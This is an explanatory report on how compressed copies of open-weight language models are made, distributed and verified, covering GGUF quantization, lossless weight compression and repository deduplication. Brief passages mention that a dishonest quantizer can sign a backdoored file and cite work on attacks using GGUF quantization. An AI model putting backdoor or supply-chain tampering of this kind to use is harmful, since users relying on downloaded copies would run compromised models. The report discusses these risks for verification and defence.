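# Compressed AI Models: How They Are Made, Distributed and Verified, and How They Drift from Their Source

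## How a model travels from developer to user

A compressed AI model is a copy of a trained model that takes less disk space and memory than the version its developer released. Large models do not fit on ordinary computers in their original form, so people who run one on their own machine usually use a compressed copy. The developer sometimes makes this copy, but often a volunteer or an unrelated company does, and users download it under the original model's name. Drift is any difference in behaviour between a copy and its source, the developer's release. A copy that has drifted still loads and produces text, so its user may never see an error message.

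### Weights, tensors and checkpoints

A large language model is a program that continues a text. What it writes depends mainly on its parameters, a very long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. Most parameters are weights, which the program multiplies by its inputs, but people commonly call all parameters "weights". GPT-2, the small 2019 model that students examine in Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*, has 124,439,808 parameters. Most models in this field have billions.

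Programs store a model's weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a tensor's rank as its number of dimensions, so a single number has rank 0, a vector (a row of numbers) rank 1 and a matrix (a grid) rank 2. A checkpoint is a saved state of all the tensors, and an "open-weight" developer lets the public download one.

A usable model needs both weights and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives each a number. A chat model also needs a chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. The weights, tokenizer, template and some metadata together form an artifact. A fault in the tokenizer, template or metadata can spoil the output even when every weight is correct.

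### From weights to words

A model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into next-token probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After "To be or not to", GPT-2 gives "be" a probability of 96.4% and the next most likely word, "become", 0.4%. After "This weekend I plan to", no word stands out, with "go" at 5.8% and "take" at 5.3%. The program running the model picks either the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The logits of "go" and "take" differ by only about 0.09, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a small change to the weights could put "take" ahead. With greedy decoding,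 the text would then continue from "take" instead of "go".

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts an existing text. For each of the $N$ tokens in the text one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms and exponentiates the result:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

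If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, its perplexity on that text is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. In Calvin University's examples, a fair coin has a perplexity of 2 and a fair die has a perplexity of 6. Lower perplexity is better. People who compress models often compare the perplexity of the copy with that of the source on the same text. This test takes little compute, but an average over thousands of tokens can barely change even when predictions for individual tokens do.

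### The size of a 70-billion-parameter model

Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit number format. The two common ones are FP16 and BF16. Both use one bit for the sign; BF16 uses eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction, FP16 five and ten, so BF16 covers a wider range of sizes in coarser steps. Sixteen bits are two bytes, and a model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 140 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 140 \text{ GB}.$$

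Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, is a convenient example because many parties have published copies of it. Meta released it in BF16, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The dashboard also notes that Meta counts 70 billion parameters, while the model repository Hugging Face counts 71 billion. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files*, a mirror of the release, shows the checkpoint as a folder with a configuration file, a licence and 30 numbered weight files, most of them between 4.3 and 4.7 GB.

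A computer running a model needs enough memory for the weights and for the text the model is processing. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, had a laptop with 64 GB of memory on the day of the release. The original was too large for it, and he wrote that he was looking forward to a "slightly quantized" copy that would leave room for his other programs. By the time he updated his post, Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a 43 GB file, compared with the 35 GB it would have been at exactly four bits per weight.

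Newer models have the same problem. Qwen3.8-27B would take about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists copies by the company unsloth that take 29.0 GB at roughly eight bits per weight and 17.6 GB at roughly five.

Some developers release models with weights already stored in fewer than 16 bits. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has most of its weights in a 4-bit format, so its 21 billion parameters take up 12.8 GiB. Mistral releases Ministral-3-3B-Instruct in an 8-bit version under the plain name and a 16-bit version with "BF16" added to the name. For such models, it matters which release a copy was made from, and "the original" doesn't identify it.

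### From the checkpoint to the user's screen

Meta's checkpoint suits the Python libraries in which researchers develop models. Many people who run models locally instead use llama.cpp, an open-source program written in C and C++, or a program built on it, such as Ollama. These programs read GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation defines as a single-file format containing the model's metadata and tensors, so the checkpoint must first be converted. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes adapting a 7-billion-parameter model and converting it with a script from the llama.cpp project, and mentions a free web service that does the same job. The conversion requires no permission from the model's developer beyond the terms of the licence.

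Conversion can keep the weights at 16 bits. The large reduction in size comes from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. A label such as Q4_K_M identifies the mix of bit widths, which PsyLite describes as 4 bits for most tensors and 6 for some that matter more. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) reports that the 16-bit checkpoint of a Japanese model for river engineering took about 15.3 GB and the Q4_K_M file about 4.7 GB. The developers then loaded the smaller file into Ollama with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and settings for the randomness of its answers. The prompt and settings don't change the weights, but they also affect what the user reads.

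Some developers quantize their own models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, an open model family, publish 8-bit, 4-bit and other versions alongside the 16-bit ones. Many other models are quantized by volunteers known by their account names, such as bartowski and TheBloke, or by the operator of the download site. A single study may use files from several of these sources. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) used six models, taking the Qwen files from Qwen itself, the SmolLM2 and Phi files from bartowski and the TinyLlama file from TheBloke.

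The finished files go to a repository, usually Hugging Face or Ollama's own library, alongside other versions of the same model. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. They also grouped files from different publishers that shared a model and a quantization label. In 724 of the 738 groups (98.1%), no two publishers had an identical file, so a model name and a quantization label such as "Q4_K_M" are not enough to identify a file.

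It is hard to say how many people depend on these copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) surveyed Hugging Face and found that quantized derivatives made up only about 4% of downloads. That figure covers models of every kind, many small enough to need no compression, and excludes Ollama's library. The share must be far higher among people who run large language models at home, but the survey does not measure it.

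In the last step, the user either runs the model with a program on their own computer or receives text from a hosting company that runs it on its servers. The information users get about their copy varies by provider, as the pages for Llama 3.3 70B show. Ollama's page gives Meta's description of the model, a 12-character identifier and the size. The *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page for LM Studio, another local program, lists a smaller file than Ollama's under the same model name. TensorBlock gives more detail on its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct GGUF* page, where it names a compatible llama.cpp version and warns of "significant quality loss" in its smallest file. In the table, bits per weight are the file size in bits divided by 70 billion parameters.

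| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | Size | Bits per weight | What its page tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 16-bit release | 140 GB | 16 | Developer, licence, documentation |
| Ollama | 43 GB | 4.9 | Meta's description, short identifier, size |
| LM Studio | 37.14 GB | 4.2 | Account name of the publisher, format, size |
| TensorBlock, smallest file | 26.375 GB | 3.0 | Compatible llama.cpp version, prompt template, quality warning |

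Ollama and LM Studio both repeat Meta's claim that the model performs about as well as a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Meta made that claim about its own release, and neither Ollama nor LM Studio gives a test result for the file it offers.

Users see even less when they go through a hosting company. A user called lucataco uploaded Replicate's *Ollama Llama 3.3 70B*, which customers had run about 17,000 times, so at least one more party stands between Meta and the person using the model. NVIDIA's *meta/llama-3.3-70b-instruct* page offers a package under Meta's model name that downloads "the optimized model for your infrastructure", so two customers with different hardware may well receive different files.

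### Three claims about a copy

Someone who vouches for a compressed copy may mean that the file is the one its publisher released, that the publisher made it correctly from the source model, or that it behaves like the source model. It is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

After release, a model can be tampered with or mixed up with another. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers replacing a model with malware, and proposes that publishers sign their models so that users can detect the swap. A signature shows who published a file, but not whether the file works well. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested two of TheBloke's files of the programming model deepseek-coder-6.7B. Nothing suggests that anyone had altered them since TheBloke uploaded them, yet they solved 5 and 6 of 15 easy programming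 tasks, while Ollama's versions solved 14. The files had no chat template, so the program running them used a generic one. With the right template, the same files solved 13 and 15.

A valid signature does not prove that a compressed file was correctly derived from its source, because the person who signs the file is usually not the person who made the source. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. Even an honest publisher may leave the file's link to its source unproven. The financial forecasting study recorded the exact version of every file it used, but according to the study, this does not certify which source weights a file came from, even when the model's developer made the file. The way to check is to repeat the compression and compare the results.

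A copy can pass that check too and still be useless. Patodiya rebuilt one of Ollama's low-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, from the developer's checkpoint. All 434 tensors matched, so the file was exactly what its recipe produces from those weights. But the rounding itself had ruined the model. It solved none of 164 programming tasks, while Ollama's 4-bit version of the same model solved 132.

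A copy made by rounding a model's weights can differ from its source by different amounts on different tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports the developer's tests of its own 8-bit copies. The 32-billion-parameter copy averaged 89.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 89.5% for the 16-bit checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter copy's average fell by 1.2 points, mostly because of lower scores on one programming test and one mathematics test. These results apply only to the developer's own files and those benchmarks, so a volunteer's 4-bit file of the same model would need its own test.

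## Lossless compression and shared storage

Lossless compression stores a model's weights in less space and lets a program restore every bit, as a ZIP archive does for a document. Quantization rounds the weights, and the originals can't be recovered from the rounded values. Lossless compression saves about a third of the space on a 16-bit language model, much less than quantization to four bits saves. A repository of many related models can save more by storing the data they share only once.

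### Why a 16-bit weight needs only about 11 bits

If $s$ is the sign bit of a BF16 weight, and $e$ and $m$ are its 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits read as whole numbers, the weight's value (leaving aside zero and a few special codes) is

$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right).$$

For example, the bits 1 01111000 1111110 give $s=1$, $e=120$ and $m=126$, so the weight is $-2^{-7} \times 1.984$, or about −0.0155. The exponent determines the weight's magnitude to within a factor of two, and the fraction determines where it falls in that range.

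An 8-bit exponent can take 256 values, but trained models use few of them. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) found only about 40 in the language models they examined, and the 12 most common covered almost 99.9% of the parameters. They suggest that training causes this. Weights start between −1 and 1 and rarely leave that range, and small amounts of noise from the training algorithm probably keep them from settling at extremely small values.

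A bell curve produces much the same pattern. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of $2^{-6}$, about 0.016. Then 30% of them lie between half and one standard deviation from zero, 27% between one and two, and 19% between a quarter and a half. Each range spans one doubling and has a single exponent, so three exponents cover 76% of the weights. A wider or narrower curve moves all the exponents up or down but hardly changes their spread, which fits Hershcovitch and colleagues' finding that different models have nearly the same exponent distribution.

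Shannon entropy measures how many bits per value such a distribution needs on average. If value $x$ occurs with frequency $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If 256 exponents were equally common, $H$ would be 8 bits and compression would save nothing. If there were only four exponents, with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, $H$ would be 1.75 bits. The bell curve above gives about 2.5 bits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of about 2.6 bits in recent language models.

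Huffman coding, a method from 1952, comes close to this limit by giving common values short codes. It joins the two rarest values into a group, adds their frequencies, and repeats until one group remains. Each join adds one bit to the front of every code in the new group. In the example with four exponents, the codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average exactly 1.75 bits. No code is the beginning of another, so a program can read 011010 only as 0, 110, 10 and needs no separators.

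The sign and fraction bits look almost random, and Zhang and colleagues leave them as they are. The total is then

$$1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 \text{ bits},$$

or 66% of the original 16. Real files come out slightly larger, partly because each Huffman code must have a whole number of bits. Zhang and colleagues' format, DFloat11, brings Llama 3.3 70B from 141.11 GB to 96.14 GB, which is 10.9 bits per weight.

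### Compression on disk and compression in memory

ZipNN and DFloat11 use the same regularity for different purposes. ZipNN makes files smaller for storage and transfer, and the user's computer restores the weights to full size before running the model. DFloat11 keeps the weights compressed in the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs most large models, and restores them in small portions as the model runs.

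Ordinary compression programs do badly on model weights because most of them look for repeated byte sequences, and neighbouring weights are largely unrelated. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that LZ4 and Snappy, two fast programs of this kind, saved nothing on most models. ZipNN instead collects all the exponents in one stream and applies only Huffman coding. To check that the order of the weights held no useful pattern, the developers shuffled a model's parameters and compressed the exponents again with Zstd, a general-purpose program, and the result was almost the same size.

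ZipNN reduces the exponents to about a third of their size. Exponents make up half of a BF16 file, so the whole file shrinks by about 33%. In a 32-bit format, the 8-bit exponent is only a quarter of the total, and the saving falls to 17%. Some older models compress much further because their weights were rounded or converted to another number type after training, which left many fraction bits at zero. The language model XLM-RoBERTa shrinks to 42% of its size for this reason. Further training fills those bits again, and the extra saving disappears.

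Hershcovitch and colleagues calculate that one 14.5 GB Mistral model, downloaded 2.77 million times a month, accounts for 40 petabytes of a repository's monthly traffic (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). ZipNN would cut that by a third, or about 13 petabytes. It would not help a user whose GPU is too small for the model.

DFloat11 can make a model fit on hardware that is too small for its 16-bit version. The 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B takes 811.71 GB, more than the 640 GB on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. In DFloat11, it takes 551.22 GB, which fits. The program restores the weights of one transformer block (one of the repeated groups of layers that make up the model), multiplies with them and discards them before it moves to the next block.

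Zhang and colleagues report that DFloat11 generates text 1.9 to 38.8 times as fast as an uncompressed model that does not fit on the GPU and has to keep part of its weights in the computer's main memory. When the uncompressed model does fit, restoring DFloat11's weights is extra work. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen 2.5 7B on a desktop machine with an NVIDIA GPU. One pass through the model took 423 milliseconds uncompressed and 537 in DFloat11, 27% longer.

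### Decoding on a GPU

Huffman codes cause this delay because they vary in length. A program cannot know where the tenth code begins until it has read the first nine, so decoding is hard to split among the thousands of simultaneous threads that make a GPU fast. NVIDIA's GPUs also run threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, so a thread with a short code has to wait for one with a long code.

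To let GPU threads decode in parallel, DFloat11 cuts the stream of codes into equal pieces, one per thread, and stores a 5-bit number for each thread that gives the position of the first complete code in its piece. Each thread first counts the exponents in its piece. These counts determine where each thread's output belongs, and the threads then write their results. A single lookup table for codes of up to 32 bits would need about 4.29 billion entries, so DFloat11 splits it into several tables of 256 entries each, which fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

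Even so, decoding remains slow. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZIPSERV*, tested existing lossless methods on an NVIDIA L40S and found that decompression alone took 1.56 to 3.44 times as long as the calculation that used the decompressed weights. Part of that time is spent moving data, because the GPU reads the compressed weights, writes the restored ones to its main memory and then reads them back for the multiplication.

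Their own system, ZipServ, gives up variable-length codes. In 99.6% of the 3,875 weight matrices they examined, the seven most common exponents were consecutive numbers, and a window of seven consecutive exponents covered 97.1% of the weights on average. ZipServ therefore gives every weight a 3-bit code. Seven of the eight possible codes stand for a position in the window, and the program adds that position to a base value to get the exponent. The eighth code marks a weight outside the window, which ZipServ stores in full. A typical weight then takes 3 + 8 = 11 bits and an exception 3 + 16 = 19, for an average of

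$$0.971 \times 11 + 0.029 \times 19 \approx 11.2 \text{ bits}.$$

This is about half a bit more than the entropy limit, but every thread now does the same amount of work. While the model generates text, ZipServ also restores the weights directly in the registers that feed the GPU's multiplication units, without writing them to main memory first. At this stage the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights, so smaller weights can make the model faster than the uncompressed original. ZipServ's developers, Fan and colleagues, report an average speedup of 1.22 times over vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, in tests on three types of GPU suited to running models.

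Bravo and colleagues' NeuralZip speeds up compression. ZipNN works out a new Huffman code for each small chunk of a model, even though many chunks have similar exponents. NeuralZip groups similar chunks and prepares one code for each group to reuse. Sharing codes loses some space, and NeuralZip recovers part of it by giving common pairs of neighbouring exponents their own codes. With the codes already prepared, it compressed models 1.81 to 21.33 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

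The preparation can take minutes. For Qwen 2.5 7B it took 268 seconds, and NeuralZip then compressed the model in 2.6 seconds, compared with 4.7 for ZipNN. Saving 2.1 seconds each time, NeuralZip makes up for the preparation time after about 127 compressions of that model. A repository could avoid most of this preparation time by reusing the codes of a related model. In Bravo and colleagues' tests, reused codes still made compression 1.77 to 16.65 times as fast, and the stored exponents grew by at most 4.9 percentage points of their original size. The method suits a developer who saves hundreds of checkpoints during training better than a volunteer who uploads a model once.

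NeuralZip's version for running models still decodes Huffman codes on the GPU, so it does not solve the GPU problem. It cut Qwen 2.5 7B's GPU memory use by 22%, but a pass took 580 milliseconds, longer than with DFloat11. Some smaller models, including several for images, ran faster compressed than uncompressed on the same machine.

### Weights already in 8 or 4 bits

Most of the saving from lossless compression disappears once a model has been quantized. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Intel researchers Heilper and Singer (2025) applied ZipNN's approach to a copy of Llama 3 70B in FP8, a format with 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. The file shrank from 63.75 GB to 52.88 GB, or 83% of its original size. All of the saving came from the exponents, which went from 4 bits to about 2.6 per weight. BF16 exponents hold the same 2.6 bits of information but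 occupy 8 bits, so FP8 has already removed most of the waste.

According to the text of the same preprint, FP8 weights shrink to between 55% and 70% of their original size. Its results table includes only one FP8 model, which shrank to 83%, so the table doesn't support the larger savings.

Heilper and Singer found that 4-bit weights did not compress, as their bit patterns looked random. 4-bit formats also store scale factors, numbers that a program multiplies with a small group of weights to restore their approximate size, and these did compress. In a copy of DeepSeek-R1 in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, the scale factors took up 39 of 395 GB and shrank to 55% of that, which made the whole model about 5% smaller. Heilper and Singer did not test the 4-bit types in llama.cpp's GGUF files, so the saving there may differ.

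### Storing shared data once

A repository that cannot shrink a file further can still avoid storing the same data twice. The simplest way is to compute a hash of each file, a short number that depends on every byte, and store only one file for each hash. *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied the language models on Hugging Face and found that about 1.18 million of 5.69 million files were exact duplicates, but that removing them would free only 8.2% of the space.

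Two versions of a file may differ in only a few places, so Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, compares pieces of files rather than whole files. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* page describes how Xet cuts files into chunks of about 64 KB. It uses a rolling hash, a function that slides along the file and looks at a few bytes at a time, and sets a boundary wherever the result matches a certain pattern. Because the boundaries depend on the content, inserting five bytes near the start leaves later boundaries at the same places in the data, and usually only the chunk with the insertion changes. If the chunks had a fixed length, the same insertion would shift every later boundary and change every later chunk.

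The uploading program then compares the hash of each chunk with the hashes of earlier chunks in the same upload and in previous uploads. For a subset of chunks, it also checks whether they exist anywhere in Xet's storage. It skips the duplicates, packs the new chunks into 64 MB blocks and uploads those.

Storing repeated data only once can save a lot of space for a set of quantized copies. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face stores one repository of Gemma 2 9B files by the volunteer bartowski in 97 GB instead of 191 GB. They got a similar result, 93 GB, by removing only whole duplicate tensors, so much of the repetition must come from tensors that several of the files share.

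Removing duplicate chunks is less useful for fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuned models took up over 99% of the storage in Wang and colleagues' count of base and fine-tuned language models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, but changing even one bit gives a chunk a new hash. Across a sample of 3,048 models, removing duplicate chunks reduced storage by 14.8%.

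ZipLLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built, therefore stores a fine-tuned model as a set of differences from its base. Its compression method, BitX, lines up the two models' weights and applies XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Their illustration uses the weight decoded earlier:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 01111000 | 1111110 | −0.0155 |
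| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 01111000 | 1111001 | −0.0152 |
| XOR | 0 | 00000000 | 0000111 | |

Thirteen of the sixteen bits in the result are zero. Over a whole model this produces long runs of zeros, which an ordinary compression program handles well. Applying XOR to the base weight and the stored result restores the fine-tuned weight. Subtracting the two weights would produce a result that compresses less well. The difference here is about −0.0003, which has the exponent 01110011 in BF16, so the eight middle bits would no longer all be zero.

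The method works only if the system knows which base a model comes from, and uploaders often omit the base or describe it vaguely. When they do, ZipLLM calculates the average number of bits per weight that differ between the model and each candidate base. With a limit of 4 bits, this test was correct in 93.5% of cases about whether two models belonged to the same family.

ZipLLM first removes duplicate files and tensors, then applies BitX to what remains. The order matters because compression hides repetition that a search for duplicates would otherwise find. On a sample that originally took up 43.19 TB, ZipLLM saved 54.1% of the storage, compared with 48.5% when BitX ran first and chunk comparison second.

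| Method | Storage saved on 3,048 models |
|---|---|
| Removing identical files | 3.2% |
| Removing identical tensors | 8.3% |
| Removing identical chunks | 14.8% |
| ZipNN, after removing identical files | 33% |
| ZipLLM | 54.1% |

The saving depends on which models are stored. BitX did well on descendants of Llama 3.1, which make up nearly half of the sample, but less well on Qwen models, which have several specialized bases and often incomplete descriptions. ZipLLM also makes one model's file depend on another's. If the base disappears from the repository, the system has to use another copy or store the differences from a close relative instead.

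Wang and colleagues suggest that a repository could keep only the source model and the settings for each quantized GGUF version, and produce the file when someone asks for it. Users would receive the same file as before only if the repository could repeat the quantization exactly.

### What "lossless" guarantees

A lossless method restores the weights it compressed bit for bit. If those weights had already been quantized from the developer's release, decompression returns the quantized weights, not the developer's. Converting weights to another format can also lose information without making the file smaller. For example, FP16 cannot represent the smallest BF16 weights exactly, so converting a BF16 checkpoint to FP16 may round some of them.

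Lossless compression preserves a model's weights exactly, but it may change the file that stores them. Xet and ZipLLM restore the original file. A DFloat11 file yields the same weights as the developer's file but contains different bytes, so its hash is different.

Identical weights also don't ensure identical output. Zhang and colleagues do describe DFloat11's output as bit-for-bit identical to the original model's, and Bravo and colleagues confirmed that models compressed with NeuralZip produced the same logits as the uncompressed versions. Bravo and colleagues ran both versions on the same type of GPU, and NeuralZip passed the restored weights to the standard multiplication routines. The same sequence of operations on the same numbers should give the same results.

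The sequence may change on another GPU or with other software. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. BF16 can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Programs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. GPUs and libraries differ in how they divide long sums, and a system like ZipServ, which uses its own multiplication routine, may also divide them differently. Even a tiny difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, such as GPT-2's "go" and "take". The uncompressed original can vary in the same way between machines, and sometimes between runs on the same machine.

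## Rounding weights to fewer bits

Lossless compression can shrink a 16-bit weight only to about 11 bits. Quantization goes further by rounding each weight to a value on a coarse grid and storing only its position on that grid. How much the rounding changes the weights depends on the number of bits, how many weights share a grid, and how the program chooses the grid.

### One scale for each block

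Most formats divide a tensor into small blocks and quantize each block separately. Take a block of four weights: 0.12, −0.40, 0.07 and 0.28. The program first chooses a scale, which is the distance between neighbouring grid values. Four bits allow 16 codes. A simple method uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and sets the scale so that the largest weight lands on the last one:

$$\text{scale} = \frac{0.40}{7} \approx 0.0571.$$

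The quantization program divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number called a code, and stores the codes with the scale. To restore a weight, the program running the model multiplies its code by the scale.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.114 | −0.006 |
| −0.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.400 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.057 | −0.013 |
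| 0.28 | 4.90 | 5 | 0.286 | +0.006 |

Rounding changes each weight in this block by at most half the scale, or about 0.029. Adding an outlier, a fifth weight of 1.40, raises the scale to 1.40/7 = 0.20 and makes the grid 3.5 times as coarse for the other weights. The first four weights then round to 0.20, −0.40, 0 and 0.20, so the weight of 0.07 becomes zero, and 0.12 and 0.28 become equal.

An outlier affects only its own block, so smaller blocks limit the damage, but each block needs its own scale. llama.cpp's standard formats use blocks of 32 weights, according to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a comparison of the program's formats. In the simplest 4-bit one, Q4_0, each block has one 16-bit scale, so the average is

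$$\frac{32 \times 4 + 16}{32} = 4.5 \text{ bits per weight}.$$

A model with 70 billion parameters then takes $70 \times 10^9 \times 4.5 / 8$ bytes, or about 39 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. Blocks of 128 weights would need 4.125 bits per weight and save another 3 GB, but an outlier would coarsen the grid for 127 other weights instead of 31.

A grid centred on zero wastes codes if the weights extend further on one side of zero than the other. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) gives the example of weights between −0.8 and 1.2. A symmetric grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, although no weight lies below −0.8, so its steps are 1.2 times as large as those of a grid fitted to the weights' range. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step of size $\Delta$ have an average square of $\Delta^2/12$, so the larger steps raise the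 average squared error by 44% ($1.2^2 = 1.44$). At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88.4% of its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro with fitted grids and 82.5% with symmetric ones.

A format has to store an offset as well as a scale to fit the grid to the range. llama.cpp's Q4_1 stores both for each block. If the offset also takes 16 bits, the average rises from 4.5 to 5 bits per weight.

The grid values need not be evenly spaced either. MXFP4, a format that several chip makers support, uses 4-bit floating-point numbers, whose possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which must be a power of two (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, 2026). The scale takes 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. With a scale of 1/16, the example block comes back as 0.125, −0.375, 0.0625 and 0.25. The largest weight changes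 too, because no power-of-two scale fits it exactly. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit numbers with finer scales, one for every 16 weights.

Quantization can also make a model write faster. llama.cpp's *quantize* guide lists measurements for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Format | Bits per weight | Size | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (unquantized) | 16.00 | 14.96 GiB | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 GiB | 51 |
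| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 GiB | 59 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 GiB | 72 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 GiB | 72 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 GiB | 80 |
| IQ1_S | 2.00 | 1.87 GiB | 80 |

The gain in speed mostly ends at four bits, at least on that machine. The program still has to turn the codes back into weights, and this takes a larger share of the time as the codes get smaller. The number in the label is also lower than the true bits per weight in every quantized row. The scales explain the whole difference for Q8_0, since 8 + 16/32 = 8.5, but only part of it for Q4_K_M.

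### K-quants and the mixture behind a label

The "K" in Q4_K_M stands for llama.cpp's k-quants, which store an offset for each block without the extra cost of Q4_1. They group blocks into superblocks of 256 weights and quantize the scales and offsets as well. The *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes a Q4_K superblock as eight blocks of 32 weights, with a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset for each block. Two 16-bit numbers per superblock turn these small codes back into real scales and offsets. The total is

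$$\frac{256 \times 4 + 8 \times (6+6) + 2 \times 16}{256} = 4.5 \text{ bits per weight},$$

the same as for Q4_0, which has no offsets.

K-quants also choose their scales differently. The simple method fits the grid to the largest weight, but another scale may suit the block better as a whole. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on attacks that use GGUF quantization, sets out the calculation. For weights $x_i$, codes $q_i$ and importance values $w_i$, the program looks for the scale $s$ and offset $m$ that minimise

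$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(x_i - (s\,q_i + m)\bigr)^2.$$

Once the codes are fixed, a short formula gives the best scale and offset. But a new scale can change the codes, so the program has to search. If the person making the file supplies no calibration data, the program derives the importance values from the weights.

Q4_K_M is a set of rules for quantizing a whole model. The rules, which are in llama.cpp's source file *llama-quant.cpp*, start from Q4_K, a format for a single tensor, and give some tensors more bits. The output matrix, which produces the logits, gets the 6-bit format Q6_K. The `attn_v` and `ffn_down` tensors also get Q6_K in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth and every third layer in between, which makes 16 layers in a 32-layer model. `attn_v` belongs to the part of a layer that combines information from earlier tokens, and `ffn_down` is the last step of the layer's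 other main part. Some small tensors stay unquantized.

These rules account for the 4.89 bits in the table. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tensors with six bits hold about 19% of the weights, so the average is

$$0.81 \times 4.5 + 0.19 \times 6.56 \approx 4.89.$$

At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 43 GB, the size of Ollama's Llama 3.3 70B file. If every tensor used 4.5 bits, it would take up the 39 GB calculated earlier.

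The same label can produce a different mix of formats, depending on the model. In Llama-type models with 70 billion parameters, `attn_v` is unusually small, so llama.cpp gives it at least five bits in every layer. The rules also depend on the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. In a model with eight experts, `attn_v` gets eight bits. If a tensor's rows don't divide evenly into groups of 256, it can't use Q4_K, so llama.cpp switches to Q5_0, which has smaller blocks.

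Publishers can override llama.cpp's standard mixture of formats. They can set the format of any tensor by name, or use `--pure` to apply one format throughout. In *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, the volunteer ubergarm publishes the full list of formats for each file. The file labelled IQ3_K stores some expert tensors in the 3-bit IQ3_K format, others in Q4_0 and everything else in Q8_0, and ubergarm notes that it is slightly larger than the recipe for the previous model, Kimi K2.5. Most publishers give only the label. Liu and Tsai found Q4_K_M files with a mixture that none of llama.cpp's standard settings produced. Even a complete list of formats may not determine every byte of a file, because the scale search can give slightly different results with a different compiler.

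llama.cpp's rules assume that the same tensors are sensitive in every model. Helcig and colleagues instead measure how much each group of layers affects the model's predictions and distribute the bits accordingly. With an average of 3.59 bits per weight, their version of Llama 3.3 70B kept its benchmark scores within the variation that random sampling causes in the original. The result concerns average scores, and the team found that keeping the next-token probabilities almost unchanged took five to six bits on average.

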